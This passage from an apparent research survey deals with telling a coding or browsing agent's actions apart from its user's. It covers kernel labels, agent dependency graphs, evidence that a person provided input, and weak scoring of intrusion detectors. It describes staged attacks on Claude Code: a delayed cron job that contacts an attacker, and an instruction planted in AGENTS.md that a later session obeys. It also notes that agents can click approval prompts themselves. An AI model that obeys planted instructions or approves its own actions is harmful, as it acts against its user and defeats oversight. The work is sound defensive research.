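An identifier in a command's environment disappears when the command and its child processes exit, so it can't reach the scheduled job in event C, but a label on the script and its schedule entry could. The kernel handles both the write that creates a script and the later request to open it, so a recorder there can label the script when it's written and pass the label to the process that opens it.

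### Labels in earlier operating systems

Researchers first used such labels to stop programs from leaking secrets. Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, trace the idea of adjusting labels as information moves back to the late 1960s. In their own system, Asbestos (2005), a label gives a level for each category of data, such as one user's records. Each process *P* has a send label *S*(*P*), which describes the data that may have influenced it, and a receive label *R*(*P*), which sets the most it may accept. Leaving aside special privileges, there are two rules:

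- *P* may send a message to *Q* only if *S*(*P*) ⊑ *R*(*Q*), meaning that no category has a higher level in *S*(*P*) than in *R*(*Q*).
- After delivery, *S*(*Q*) becomes *S*(*Q*) ⊔ *S*(*P*), which takes the higher of the two levels in each category.

Under the second rule, labels accumulate. A web server that handled many users would soon have all their labels and be unable to reply to anyone. Asbestos avoids this with "event processes", which keep each user's data in a separate compartment of one process.

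*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) presents a system that uses the same kind of label. In its main example, a virus scanner must take on the label of a user's private files before it can read them, and the kernel then stops it from sending anything to the network. Only a program that owns a category can remove that category's label. In the example, that program is 110 lines long and does little more than pass the scan result to the user.

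Flume brought labels of this kind to Linux by attaching sets of tags to processes. Krohn and Tromer argue that Asbestos's design leaves programs with some high-capacity hidden channels for leaking data, and they prove that Flume's design does not.

An unnecessary label in Asbestos or HiStar might block a harmless message, but one used for attribution on a laptop shared with an agent could lead someone to blame the agent for something the developer did. The older systems also relied on programs to declare their own labels. Bao and colleagues point out that those systems can't observe a user's request to a model inside an encrypted connection.

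### How AgentLoupe assigns and passes on a label

AgentLoupe creates a label when it recognises a prompt:

1. **Read the model traffic.** It reads requests and replies in unencrypted form, as AgentSight does.
2. **Recognise a prompt.** The direction of the traffic separates requests from replies. A search for keywords then identifies prompts. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats these words come near the start of a message, so the kernel doesn't have to read all of it.
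3. **Assign an identifier.** For each new, independent prompt, the kernel gives the thread that sent it, and its connection, a number higher than any before. (A thread is one line of execution within a process.)
4. **Pass it on.** The number moves to other processes, files and sockets under the rules below.
5. **Group the records.** Every record has a number, so a separate program can collect all the records for one interaction without guessing from their times or text.

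| What happens | Where the label goes |
|---|---|
| A process starts another | Parent → child |
| A process writes a file | Process → file |
| A process opens a file | File → process |
| A process executes a file | File → process |
| A process connects or sends data | Process → socket |
| A process receives data | Socket → process |

Step 3 depends on step 2, which is hard because an agent program sends the model a new request after each tool call, usually with the earlier conversation in it. AgentLoupe has to tell these requests from new prompts, and a mistake would split one interaction or merge two.

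### Event C, from the prompt to the scheduled job

Suppose the developer asks the agent for a script that clears out old reports every hour. Leaving out the developer's edit for now, AgentLoupe's rules would produce the following labels:

| Time | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent program sends the developer's prompt to the model | The sending thread gets 41 |
| 10:01 | The agent program starts a shell | The shell inherits 41 |
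| 10:01 | The shell writes cleanup.sh and a schedule entry | Both files get 41 |
| 10:05 | The agent program exits | The files keep 41 |
| 11:00 | Cron opens the schedule | Cron gets 41 |
| 11:00 | Cron starts a new shell | The shell inherits 41 |
| 11:00 | The shell opens cleanup.sh and starts rm | rm inherits 41 |

The label remains after the agent exits because AgentLoupe stores it under the file's identity in the kernel, not under a process. The rm process can therefore be traced to the 10:00 prompt, even though none of its ancestors is the agent program. The system calls that Bao and colleagues list don't include deletion, so the record would show rm starting with label 41 but might not show the deletion itself.

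Other systems show how long such a label might last. Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues, attaches a simpler yes-or-no marker to files. In their test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two kinds of processor and two ways of storing the marker. One such read came tens of seconds after the agent's main work ended, a much shorter delay than in event C. The marker lasts only while the kernel keeps its record of the file in memory, so a reboot or a severe shortage of memory can erase it. HiStar avoided this by restoring the entire system state from disk, including labels. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, and Bao and colleagues describe no way of restoring them after a reboot. A job scheduled for next month might therefore run without its label if the machine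 reboots first.

### Two staged attacks

Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two attacks with Claude Code. The first was the delayed scheduled job described earlier. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries over five interactions with the model. The labels linked the original request to the script, the scheduled run and the connection to the attacker's address.

In the second attack, an instruction was planted during one session in AGENTS.md, a file of standing guidance that coding agents read when they start. The agent read the file in a later session and, when the user made an ordinary request, ran the planted command instead. The attack produced 126 log entries over five interactions in two sessions.

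The second attack shows why AgentLoupe gives every prompt a new identifier. When the later session opened AGENTS.md, it took on the label of the interaction that had written the file. Without a new identifier, everything the session did afterward would have counted as part of the earlier one. AgentLoupe gave the user's new request its own identifier and recorded a link to the old one. An investigator can follow that link to the planted instruction and still keep the two sessions apart.

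Both results improve on process ancestry, which would have lost the trail at cron in the first case and at the start of a new session in the second. But in each case the researchers knew the answer in advance and needed to trace one true path. They didn't report a person working on the same files, so the tests don't measure how often a label would end up on a person's work.

### When the developer edits the script

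Now suppose that at 10:30 the developer opens cleanup.sh in an editor and adds another folder to the list of things to delete. At 11:00 the job empties that folder, which held important files.

Bao and colleagues don't discuss edits by a person, but under their rules the editor has no label until it opens the script and takes on label 41. When the developer saves, the editor passes label 41 back to the file. The deletion then has label 41 and is traced to the agent, although the developer wrote the line that caused it. The log also contains the editor's write, so an investigator who checked every process with label 41 could still find the developer's part.

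A recorder could follow other rules, provided that it also had a label for the developer, here called *D*:

| Rule | Label after the edit | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old label | 41 | Blaming the agent for the developer's line |
| Replace it | *D* | Blaming the developer for the agent's lines |
| Keep both | {41, *D*} | None, but the label doesn't show who wrote which line |

Replacing the label would be especially dangerous, because a developer who opened a malicious script, fixed its spacing and saved it would become its only recorded author.

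HiStar fixed a file's label when a program created it, and the kernel refused any write that would have moved data from a more restricted source into a less restricted file, so a write never required a new label. A recorder that only observes cannot refuse the write and has to label the result.

AgentLoupe has to make the same choice between two of the agent's own interactions. Suppose interaction 57 adds a second job to the schedule before 11:00. The schedule file, cron and the new shell then have label 57. When the shell opens cleanup.sh, AgentLoupe doesn't replace 57 with the older 41, so it groups the deletion with the wrong interaction. It records the rejected transfer, so an investigator who looks for the link to 41 can still find it.

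### Why sets of labels grow

A set avoids these choices by keeping everything. If *L*(*x*) is the set of labels on *x*, then whenever *u* affects *v*:

*L*(*v*) becomes *L*(*v*) ∪ *L*(*u*)

The set never loses a label unless some other rule removes one. That is what an investigator needs for a single script, because {41, *D*} correctly identifies both authors, but the set becomes less useful as labels accumulate. Suppose the agent has handled 20 prompts and changed a different source file for each, and the developer has edited one more. A compiler that opens all 21 files takes on 21 labels and passes them to the finished program. If the program then deletes something, its label set includes the party responsible along with 20 others, which is dependency explosion again, with labels in place of edges.

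Removing labels would keep the sets small, but somebody would need the authority to do it. In HiStar the owner of the data has that authority, which makes sense for secrets. Authorship is different because a developer who reviews and accepts an agent's script takes some responsibility for it, but the agent still wrote it. Adding a record of the review would be better than deleting the agent's label.

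Recording each version of the file as a separate node in a provenance graph would also help, because the graph would show that the agent wrote the first version and the developer's editor wrote the second. A set of labels doesn't show this order. If the recorder also kept a copy of each version, comparing them would identify the line the developer added.

*PACE* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls, goes further by recording a separate origin for each argument, memory entry and output field. For a delete command, it might record that the folder name came from the developer's message and an option came from a README. But it tracks only values that pass through the agent's tool calls, so it wouldn't cover a line the developer typed into an ordinary editor.

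### False labels and missing labels

Over-labelling happens when a label reaches something the interaction didn't really affect. Applied strictly, AgentLoupe's rules would cause a good deal of it on a shared laptop:

- **The developer's shell.** Suppose the agent adds a shortcut to the settings file that every new shell reads. Each shell the developer opens afterwards takes on the agent's label, and so does every command typed there. In event A, rm 301 would then have the agent's label, just as rm 302 does in event B.
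- **Cron.** Once cron has label 41, it passes the label to every job it starts, including the operating system's own maintenance.
- **The editor.** After opening cleanup.sh, the editor would put label 41 on any other file the developer saved from the same process.
- **The browser.** If the agent program sends its click in event D over a local socket, the browser takes on the agent's label. This would correctly connect the website request to the agent, which ancestry can't do. But the developer's next click, in another tab, would get the same label.

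AgentLoupe's fresh identifiers don't solve these cases because they depend on a new prompt, which cron, an editor or a developer's shell never sends. AgentLoupe also blocks labels from crossing between sessions, and it lets users exclude particular paths or set labels to expire. These measures might remove much of the excess labelling, but each can also remove a true link. For example, a label that expires after a day would be gone before a weekly job ran.

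Agent-Warden can also apply false labels because it marks the parent of any marked process that exits, even if the parent never used anything the child produced. Cui and colleagues chose this rule to avoid losing track of short-lived helper processes, and they acknowledge that it can create false links. If the rule applied to the agent program itself, quitting the agent would mark the shell the developer started it from. Cui and colleagues also note that the system manager systemd can become the recorded parent of a process whose original parent has exited. If systemd were marked, the services it started afterwards could inherit the marker.

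An investigator can attribute fewer actions to the agent by mistake by checking how a process got its label. If rm inherited the label directly from the agent program, the agent almost certainly ran it. If the label came from a settings file that a shell opened, the agent may have influenced only a shortcut. AgentLoupe records each transfer, so this check is possible, but grouping events by label alone treats both cases the same.

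The opposite error is failing to apply a label. AgentLoupe passes a file's label to a process when the process opens the file, so a program that opened the file before the agent wrote to it would get no label from reading the new text. Agent-Warden handles that case because it acts when the program reads the file, but it doesn't cover files that a program maps into its memory, or data sent through pipes and sockets. Labels also stay in one computer's kernel, so if the agent uploads a script and another machine runs it, the second machine has no label to pass on.

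A label is only as reliable as the rules that assign it, so Bao and colleagues go too far when they call the link between an event and its interaction "definitive" because every event has a label. They are more careful later, where they write that the false-positive and false-negative rates of label propagation "remain unquantified" and call for tests on varied work in which the true chains are known. A useful test of whether labels can tell an agent's actions from its user's would have a developer and an agent share a project for several days, with a separate record of who did what.

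### Recording dependencies inside the agent program

The kernel can't show which messages led the model to choose an action. PCAS, the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, records that history inside the agent's own software. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes the system under its new name, FORGE. The old abbreviation can be confusing because Surapani and colleagues use it for a "Provenance-Centric Agentic System" that they credit to a different group.

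PCAS adds recording code at the points where an agent framework calls the model, passes messages between agents or runs a tool. Each message, tool call and result becomes a node in a graph, with edges from the earlier events it depends on. A tool's result depends on the message that requested it, and a message from the model depends on every message in the history the model received. Tracing backward from a tool call therefore returns everything that could have influenced it.

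Before a tool call runs, PCAS checks the graph against rules written in advance. One rule blocks an email to an outside address if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file. In a test with five attempts to steal data this way, all five succeeded when the agent had only a written instruction not to leak anything, and none succeeded with PCAS.

Palumbo and colleagues accept extra edges because an extra edge can only make the system block more, whereas a missing edge could let an attack through. For attribution, the extra edges bring back the problem of the model's context. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating multi-agent systems, describes this as a worse dependency explosion than the one that led researchers to divide processes into units.

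In one experiment, Palumbo and colleagues measured the drawbacks of coarse labels by using PCAS to enforce two policies on AgentDojo, the collection of prompt-injection attacks mentioned earlier. One policy blocked any consequential action once untrusted text had entered the context. The other checked whether the user had requested the action and where its target came from.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
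|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request to the model | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| The same, plus a label on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| The same, plus checks on each action and its target | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The finer checks stopped nearly as many attacks and let the agent finish almost twice as many tasks. The experiment tested blocking rather than attribution, but it suggests that a label on the whole context covers a lot of harmless work.

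PCAS also distinguishes user messages from those the model wrote, which helps determine who initiated an action. It records each user message as depending on the last message the user could see. Palumbo and colleagues call this a convention rather than a causal claim, since a person may type something unrelated to the previous reply.

The graph ends where the agent's software ends. Palumbo and colleagues make no guarantees about actions that bypass the code they have modified, and a tool call that runs a script counts as one event whatever the script does. The two kinds of record therefore cover different parts of the four events:

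| Event | AgentLoupe's labels | PCAS's graph |
|---|---|---|
| A | No label, unless the shell has picked one up | Nothing |
| B | The interaction that led to the command | The tool call and the messages behind it |
| C | The interaction that wrote the script, with the developer's edit under the same label | The tool call that wrote the script, but not the edit or the scheduled run |
| D | Possibly the right interaction, but also the developer's later clicks | The tool call for the click, but not the browser's request |

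Together they could trace event C from the deletion back to the script, and from the script to the text the model had read before writing it. Linking the two systems would still require a shared identifier or a match between the tool call and the file. Combining them would help little with event A, because neither system labels the developer. A missing label, like a missing environment marker, is weak evidence that a person acted.

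## Evidence that a person was at the keyboard

The methods so far identify the agent's actions directly and the person's only by elimination. To show that the developer deleted docs/draft.txt, an investigator needs evidence of the developer's own activity, such as a record of someone typing the command.

Most work on this problem comes from malware research. A hidden program might send spam from someone's computer, and researchers wanted to separate its network traffic from the traffic the user requested.

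### Input shortly before the event

*Design and Implementation of an Extrusion-based Break-In Detector for Personal Computers* (Cui, Katz and Tan) presents BINDER, which looks for outbound connections that the user didn't intend. BINDER treats a connection as intended if the application makes it right after the user types or clicks, and as a possible sign of a break-in if no input came first. It doesn't check whether the destination has anything to do with what the user clicked, and it has no protection against malware that forges input events.

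Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2009), in *Not-a-Bot (NAB)*, moved the check to a place where malware in the operating system can't reach it. Their "attester" is about 500 lines of code in the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, and it receives keyboard and mouse events directly. A security chip called a TPM releases the attester's signing key only if the computer started with the genuine code. An email then goes out as follows:

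1. The email program gives the attester a hash of the message, a short number computed from its full content.
2. The attester checks how long ago it last saw a key press or mouse click.
3. If that was within the last second, the attester signs the hash. Otherwise it refuses.
4. The receiving server checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used it before.

Because the signature covers the content, a program can't attach it to a different message. The attester also waits at least a second between signatures.

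Gummadi and colleagues tested the check on a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 volunteers at Intel, combined with recorded malware traffic. They assumed the worst case, in which the malware waits for human input before sending anything. The check still stopped more than 92% of the spam that gets past ordinary filters and 87% of fraudulent ad clicks, without blocking any human requests.

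Those figures are weak evidence about agents. Spam programs of the time sent tens of thousands of messages in a few hours, so limiting them to the pace of human input stopped most of the messages. An agent may make only a few requests a minute. If the developer types or clicks during 30% of all seconds and the agent acts at unrelated times, about 30% of the agent's actions will follow physical input within a second. The attester would sign those actions even if the developer was writing an email in another window, because it doesn't check which program received the input. Gummadi and colleagues call the timing an approximate indicator.

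They also considered comparing each request with the user's recent keystrokes, but dropped the idea because people switch windows, paste text and overwrite what they have written, which complicates matching. The comparison might work better for event A. If the keyboard recorded "rm draft.txt" and Enter while the developer's shell was in front, that would be strong evidence that someone typed the command. But a developer can also rerun an old command by pressing the up arrow and Enter, and those two keys match any command in the shell's history.

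In event C, nobody needs to be at the laptop when the job runs, so the attester would refuse to sign a request from it. The refusal would correctly indicate that nobody had used the keyboard, but it wouldn't show who had scheduled the job. Not-a-Bot lets users approve a script's future messages by pressing a special key combination and entering how many to approve. The messages may not exist yet, so the user approves them unseen, and another program could steal the approvals by faking the script's process ID.

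### What the person saw when clicking

A genuine click does not always show that the user intended what happens next. *Gyrus* (Jang, Chung and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone sending a friend $2 through PayPal. The click shows that the person wanted to send money, but not how much or to whom, so malware could change the payment to $2,000 for a stranger.

Gyrus runs the user's applications in a virtual machine and monitors them from outside it. A helper program inside the virtual machine reads the text boxes through the Windows accessibility service, which UIScope also uses. Gyrus then draws its own copy of each box over the original, so the user reads and corrects the same text that Gyrus has recorded. When the user physically clicks "Send", Gyrus stores the text and lets out only a message that matches it. The message doesn't have to leave within a set time after the click,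 so an email written offline can go out later.

In tests, Gyrus blocked three spam programs, as well as malicious scripts planted in Gmail, Facebook and PayPal pages, and it let the user's own messages through. Jang and colleagues did not measure how often Gyrus makes mistakes over months of ordinary use. It added an average of 39 milliseconds to each key press and 43 milliseconds to each click, delays that are hard to notice.

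The design assumes that the hypervisor and Gyrus's own virtual machine are secure, that attackers can't physically access the hardware, and that all physical input reaches Gyrus first. Someone must also describe each application's buttons and message format in advance. This is manageable for a few email and payment services, but much harder for every website an agent might visit.

If an agent drafted an email and the developer read it and clicked "Send", Gyrus would probably accept the email as the developer's. This is a reasonable way to decide who authorized the email, but it would misidentify who wrote it.

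### Physical input and generated input

Not-a-Bot and Gyrus both rely on telling physical key presses from ones created by software, which applications often can't do. In *Data-Provenance Verification For Secure Hosts*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues wrote a Linux program that injected fake key presses that applications couldn't distinguish from real ones.

Xu and colleagues address this by recording where each key press came from. A kernel module takes events from the keyboard driver, signs each one with a TPM-protected key, and sends it to a trusted server for checking. Key presses injected by a program at a higher level have no valid signature, and the system recognised the forged ones in the test. Ten people also typed for five minutes each, producing 28,612 events, which took an average of 1.3 milliseconds each to process. That part of the test measured speed, so it gives no error rate for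 forgeries. The researchers assume that nobody tampers with the kernel's signing code or the keyboard driver while the computer is running.

Agents have made program-generated input common. An agent that operates a graphical interface typically takes a screenshot, has its model pick a point on it, and generates a click there. Operating systems mark some of this input. Windows, for example, sets an "injected" flag on key presses and clicks that programs create through its standard function, and monitoring software can read the flag. On Linux, a program with the necessary rights can create a virtual keyboard, and the kernel handles its key presses much like those from a real one. The module by Xu and colleagues might also sign these key presses, because they could enter the system below the point where the module collects events.

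Browsers mark events with a property called isTrusted, which is false when a script on the web page created the event. The property doesn't show whether a person was at the keyboard. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, note that agents working through browser-automation software produce trusted events, as people do.

People also use software that creates key presses and clicks the same way an agent does, including on-screen keyboards, dictation software, macro programs and many remote-control tools. A developer who controls an office laptop from home may produce no physical input on it. Gummadi and colleagues handle one such case, email sent through a remote terminal, by having the attester on the person's own machine sign the message, which works only if both machines take part.

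Physical input doesn't prove that a person was there, either. A malicious USB device can present itself as a keyboard and type commands on its own. Google's *USB keystroke injection protection* (2020) describes a Linux tool that disconnects devices that type implausibly fast, but a device that types slowly enough gets past it.

### Typing and pointer movement

Several recent studies examine whether typing, scrolling and pointer movement distinguish agents from people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and write in a forum on a test website. The agents included Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet.

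The agents' pointers jumped to each click with no movement in between. Some agents pasted their text or filled in fields directly. When instructed to type, Claude left less than a millisecond between keys. The students typed more slowly and far less evenly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

A classifier using 50 features of this kind separated the students and the seven agents almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. When Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tested it on a task it hadn't seen in training, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Those scores also reflect cases where the classifier mistook one agent for another, so they don't show how often it mistook a person for an agent.

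Adding the browser's fingerprint, which includes screen size and installed fonts, brought the scores on unseen tasks back above 0.93. But the students used their own computers and the agents ran on others, so the fingerprint partly identified the machine. It would not help in event D, where the agent uses the developer's own browser.

Choudhary and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a browser-automation tool. They first tried four detectors that sorted sessions into only two categories, human and bot. Three misclassified between 30.0% and 39.1% of Claude's sessions as human, and the fourth misclassified none. With "agent" as a third category, the detectors they tested missed none of Claude's sessions.

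The detectors relied mainly on the absence of the stream of small pointer movements that a mouse produces. Playwright doesn't generate these movements, so the detectors recognised the automation tool rather than any sign of a model's reasoning. The perfect score also calls for some caution, because the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, while Claude filled in forms, scrolled and read pages. Some of the difference may therefore come from the tasks or the way they were recorded.

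Agents that work from screenshots can leave different traces. *Whose Agent Are You?* found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved the pointer from one click to the next and entered text one character at a time. Jumping pointers and pasted text are therefore features of particular agent programs, and an update could change them.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) included one such agent, OpenAI's Codex Computer Use, in a study of 72 human, 216 agent and 432 bot visits to a test shop. All four of its classifiers recognised the 24 human visits held back for testing, and their only errors were confusing bots and agents. This is encouraging, but with only 24 human test visits, the true rate of wrongly rejecting people could still be as high as about 12% (at 95% confidence). The paper also describes timing patterns as unreliable because they are easy to alter.

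These studies classify whole visits, each by one party, whereas Event D requires classifying one click in a session that is mostly the developer's. In the FP-Agent study, the classifier based on behaviour alone kept improving for about three minutes, and a single click provides far less evidence. A click with no pointer movement before it may indicate an agent, but people also produce such clicks when they tap a touchscreen, or select a button with the keyboard and press Enter. Many blind people use websites this way all day, so a rule based on pointer movement would keep mistaking them for agents. Deliberate imitation would make such rules even less reliable.

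### What an approval proves

A simpler way to get evidence of a person is to ask the user to confirm each action. Gummadi and colleagues considered having the attester take over the screen and ask the user about each email. They rejected this because people find such prompts annoying and learn to click OK every time, which defeats the purpose. Users could easily form the same habit with an agent that asks permission for every command.

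How much an approval proves depends on how the computer collected it and what it stored:

| Record | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A click on "Allow" | Something accepted the request | Whether a person or a program clicked |
| A physical click on "Allow" | Someone at the laptop probably accepted it | Who it was, and whether they read the request |
| A fingerprint check | Someone with a registered fingerprint was present and responded | What they thought they were approving |
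| A fingerprint check signed together with the exact command | The same, for that command | Whether they read and understood it |

The first row matters because an agent that can operate the screen may be able to click "Allow" itself. A fingerprint is much harder for software to produce, but a record that contains only "fingerprint accepted" doesn't connect the touch to any particular action. Signing the command along with the result, as Not-a-Bot does with a message, would connect the two. The dialog must also show the real command, for the reason in the PayPal example. Even then, the developer can't tell from "run cleanup.sh" what the script will delete.

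The time between a prompt and its approval can show that the developer didn't read the prompt. At four words a second, a 100-word prompt takes 25 seconds to read, so a developer who approved it after one second can't have read it all. A long delay proves much less, because the developer may have been away from the keyboard.

A standing permission, such as a setting that always allows a certain command, is weaker evidence of authority than approval of a single action, because the developer gave the permission before there was a specific action to review.

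### Event D with a record of input

In the earlier timeline for event D, the agent told the browser to click "Delete", the developer clicked a headline in another tab, and the browser then sent the deletion request. The methods would treat that request differently:

| Method | Likely result | Does it separate the agent from the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| BINDER | Intended, because the connection opened after the developer opened the page | No |
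| Not-a-Bot | Signed, if the request left within a second of the headline click | No |
| Gyrus | Blocked, if someone had described the "Delete" button to it | Yes |
| Signed input events, extended to the mouse | A physical click on the headline but none on "Delete" | Partly |
| A classifier for whole visits | Probably human, because most of the activity was the developer's | No |

Not-a-Bot's result would be the most dangerous in a dispute, because an investigator could easily take it as proof that the developer clicked "Delete". The signature would be genuine and cover the deletion request, and someone had used the mouse within the previous second.

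The signed input events are more useful when the investigator also has the browser's record of clicks. The browser registered two clicks but the mouse produced only one, so software must have created the click on "Delete". The developer didn't make that click with the mouse, but may have used a macro or an accessibility tool. The agent's tool call would show which program created the click. If the developer had been working through a remote-control tool, neither click would match a physical event, and the comparison couldn't tell them apart.

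If the website had asked for a fingerprint before deleting anything, the developer's touch would have proved that they were there and had consented in some way. But if the prompt had read only "Confirm it's you", the developer might have thought it came from the page with the headline.

### The privacy cost

A complete record of input includes passwords, private messages and everything the developer typed and then deleted. The system by Xu and colleagues sends every key press to a remote server, encrypted in transit but readable by whoever runs the server. Gyrus reads the text boxes in the applications it protects and decrypts their web traffic on the user's machine. The exact timing of key presses is also sensitive, because some security systems recognise people by their typing rhythm.

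Not-a-Bot reveals much less. Its signatures are anonymous, and for web requests they omit the time since the last key press so that websites can't closely track a user's activity. Because of the anonymity, an investigator couldn't tell from a signature alone whose computer it came from.

Records like those from the Intel volunteers could be a compromise for a work laptop. They included the number of key presses and clicks in each second, the application in front and the network connections, but not which keys people pressed. For event A, such a record could show that someone was typing in the terminal just before rm 301 started, without storing any passwords. For event D, it would also need the position of each click, because the browser was in front the whole time. Even the basic version shows when an employee was working and in which program, and the Intel study collected it at home as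 well as in the office.

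## How accurate provenance-based detection has proved

Researchers have tested provenance graphs most heavily for detecting intrusions, and many published scores are close to perfect. Those scores are weak evidence of how well a graph can distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, because many fall sharply under stricter tests and because detectors are built to find attacks, which either the agent or the user could carry out.

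### How a detector learns what is normal

SLEUTH relied on rules that people wrote. Most newer detectors instead learn from a period without attacks and flag whatever departs from it. *Kairos* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) is a typical example:

1. **Build the graph.** Kairos reads the log in order and builds a provenance graph whose edges have nine types, such as read, write and clone.
2. **Turn names into numbers.** It splits a path such as /home/admin/clean into /home, /home/admin and the full path, converts each part into 16 numbers and adds them up. Files in the same folder therefore get similar numbers.
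3. **Keep a history.** Each node also has a list of 100 numbers, called its state, which starts at zero and changes after every event involving the node.
4. **Predict the event.** When an event connects two nodes, a neural network takes their states and those of some neighbours, as they stood just before the event. It gives each of the nine event types a probability.
5. **Measure the error.** If the network gave probability *p* to the type of event that happened, the error is −ln *p*. An event with a predicted probability of 90% has an error of 0.1, and one with 1% has an error of 4.6.
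6. **Pick out suspicious nodes.** In each 15-minute window, a node is suspicious if it is rare in normal use and took part in an event with an unusually large error.
7. **Raise an alarm.** Kairos groups windows that share suspicious nodes and multiplies their scores. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds a limit set on attack-free data.

Training adjusts Kairos's network until its errors on harmless events are small. Kairos can catch new attacks because nobody has to describe them in advance, but it also reacts to harmless activity that was not in its training data. In one test, all the false alarms came from screencap, a program missing from that data.

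On seven recordings from DARPA's programmes, Kairos flagged every window that contained attack activity. In one recording, where 3,119 of 32.4 million events belonged to the attack, it flagged all nine attack windows and two of the 218 harmless ones.

In another recording it flagged seven attack windows and nine harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues later counted the nine as correct because they involved a web server that the attacker had broken into earlier and that was now serving ordinary requests. They argue that anything once compromised remains a problem. That is a sensible rule for a defender but would be a poor one for attribution, because it assigns the server's ordinary work to the attacker.

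Scoring by window also reveals little about accuracy on individual events. In the first recording, the flagged windows held about 3.4 million events. Kairos reduces these to a summary graph with a few dozen edges, but the headline scores don't measure whether those are the right edges.

### What counts as a correct alarm

In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bilot and Pasquier (2025) describe other generous ways of scoring. Some researchers label everything within two steps of an attack as malicious, and others label everything that descends from it. When Bilot, Pasquier and their co-workers checked the DARPA recordings by hand, they found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes in each, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

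Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, show how much this matters. They took 994 alarms from a detector called ThreaTrace and scored them in four ways, without changing a single alarm:

| List of malicious nodes | An alarm must be on a listed node | Credit for being within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's own list | 0.7% correct | 93.8% correct |
| The stricter list made for Orthrus, another detector | 0.9% correct | 3.7% correct |

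Only seven of the 994 alarms were on nodes in ThreaTrace's own list. The 93.8% figure comes from counting every listed node near an alarm as found, so 994 alarms produce 12,847 "detections".

Two steps is too far for attribution. In the earlier example, shell 1 is two steps from rm 302, with the agent program between them. Under this rule, a detector could get full credit for flagging the developer's shell when the agent had deleted the file.

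### Tuning on the test

A detector's score also depends on how its makers chose the version to report. Training produces a series of saved models, and a researcher who picks the one that does best on the test is using information that nobody would have in practice. Moon and colleagues found that the released code for four of nine detectors used the test's attack labels to choose a model or an alarm threshold.

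The effect was measured with 160 trained models, using a score called attack detection precision (ADP), which is 1 if a detector finds every attack without false alarms and close to 0 if it finds them only among many false alarms. Choosing the saved version of a model without the test labels lowered average ADP by 0.16 to 0.33. On one recording, the ADP of a detector called Velox fell from 0.755 to 0.423.

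*GRASP* (2026) gives another reason to doubt perfect scores. On Cadets, one of the most popular recordings, normal behaviour changes after the first attack, so a detector of unusual activity should raise some false alarms. Yet Velox's reported precision there was 1.00.

Setting the alarm limit without knowing which nodes are malicious is difficult. A common method is to use the highest score from an attack-free trial period. If the trial has *N* scores and nothing about the computer changes, each harmless node afterwards has a 1 in (*N* + 1) chance of exceeding the limit. With 1,000 trial scores and 100,000 harmless nodes afterwards, there would be about 100 false alarms. In one test by Moon and colleagues, using less of the same day's trial data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464.

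A detector's measured precision can also depend on the random starting point of its training. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, trained Orthrus five times on Cadets with different starting points. Its precision averaged 0.600 with a standard deviation of 0.548, which is only possible if precision was about 1 in three runs and about 0 in the other two. A paper based on a single run could therefore have reported near-perfect precision or almost none.

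### Simple detectors do as well

Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading detectors in one framework and concluded that they are "not viable for practical deployment". The paper lists nine shortcomings, including coarse alarms, unstable results and comparisons with untuned competing detectors. Bilot and colleagues' 2026 toolkit, which grew out of this work, gives every detector the same data preparation and labels.

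They also built Velox, which drops most of the graph. It converts the names of the two nodes in an event into numbers, from which a small network predicts the type of system call. Velox matched the best existing detection on five of seven DARPA datasets, which suggests that the attacks in these recordings stand out by their node names alone. Bilot and Pasquier note a criticism that the recordings contain artificial background activity and overly conspicuous attacks.

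Later work supports the criticism of complex detectors more clearly than it supports Velox. In tests by Moon and colleagues, the standard version of Velox averaged an ADP of 0.18 on Cadets, though a version that encoded file paths differently scored 1.00. They also found a bug that gave Velox some information about the graph's structure through inputs that were meant to exclude it.

Guerra and colleagues tested an even simpler method, an allowlist that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. They compared it with four learned detectors on four DARPA recordings. They used the same labels throughout and set the alarm thresholds without the test data. The allowlist had the best F1 score on every recording.

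Even the best method performed poorly, with F1 scores between 0.006 and 0.273. But the researchers' own detector, Theseus, ranked attacks well on the recording with the most complete process and file names. Lowering its alarm threshold raised its F1 on that recording from 0.251 to 0.623, well above the allowlist's, but the researchers found that threshold from the test results.

Average precision alone can mislead. On Cadets, Velox had an average precision of 88% but an F1 of 0.007, which means that its alarms were mostly right but it found well under 1% of the attack processes. A security team may need only one correct alarm per attack, but someone investigating a particular deletion needs an answer for that deletion.

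AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack process gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector called Magic had an AUC of 0.997 on one recording, but its average precision, which measures how free of false alarms the top of its ranking is, was 0.006. Attack processes were so rare that even the small share of harmless processes with high scores greatly outnumbered them.

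### Results on computers in everyday use

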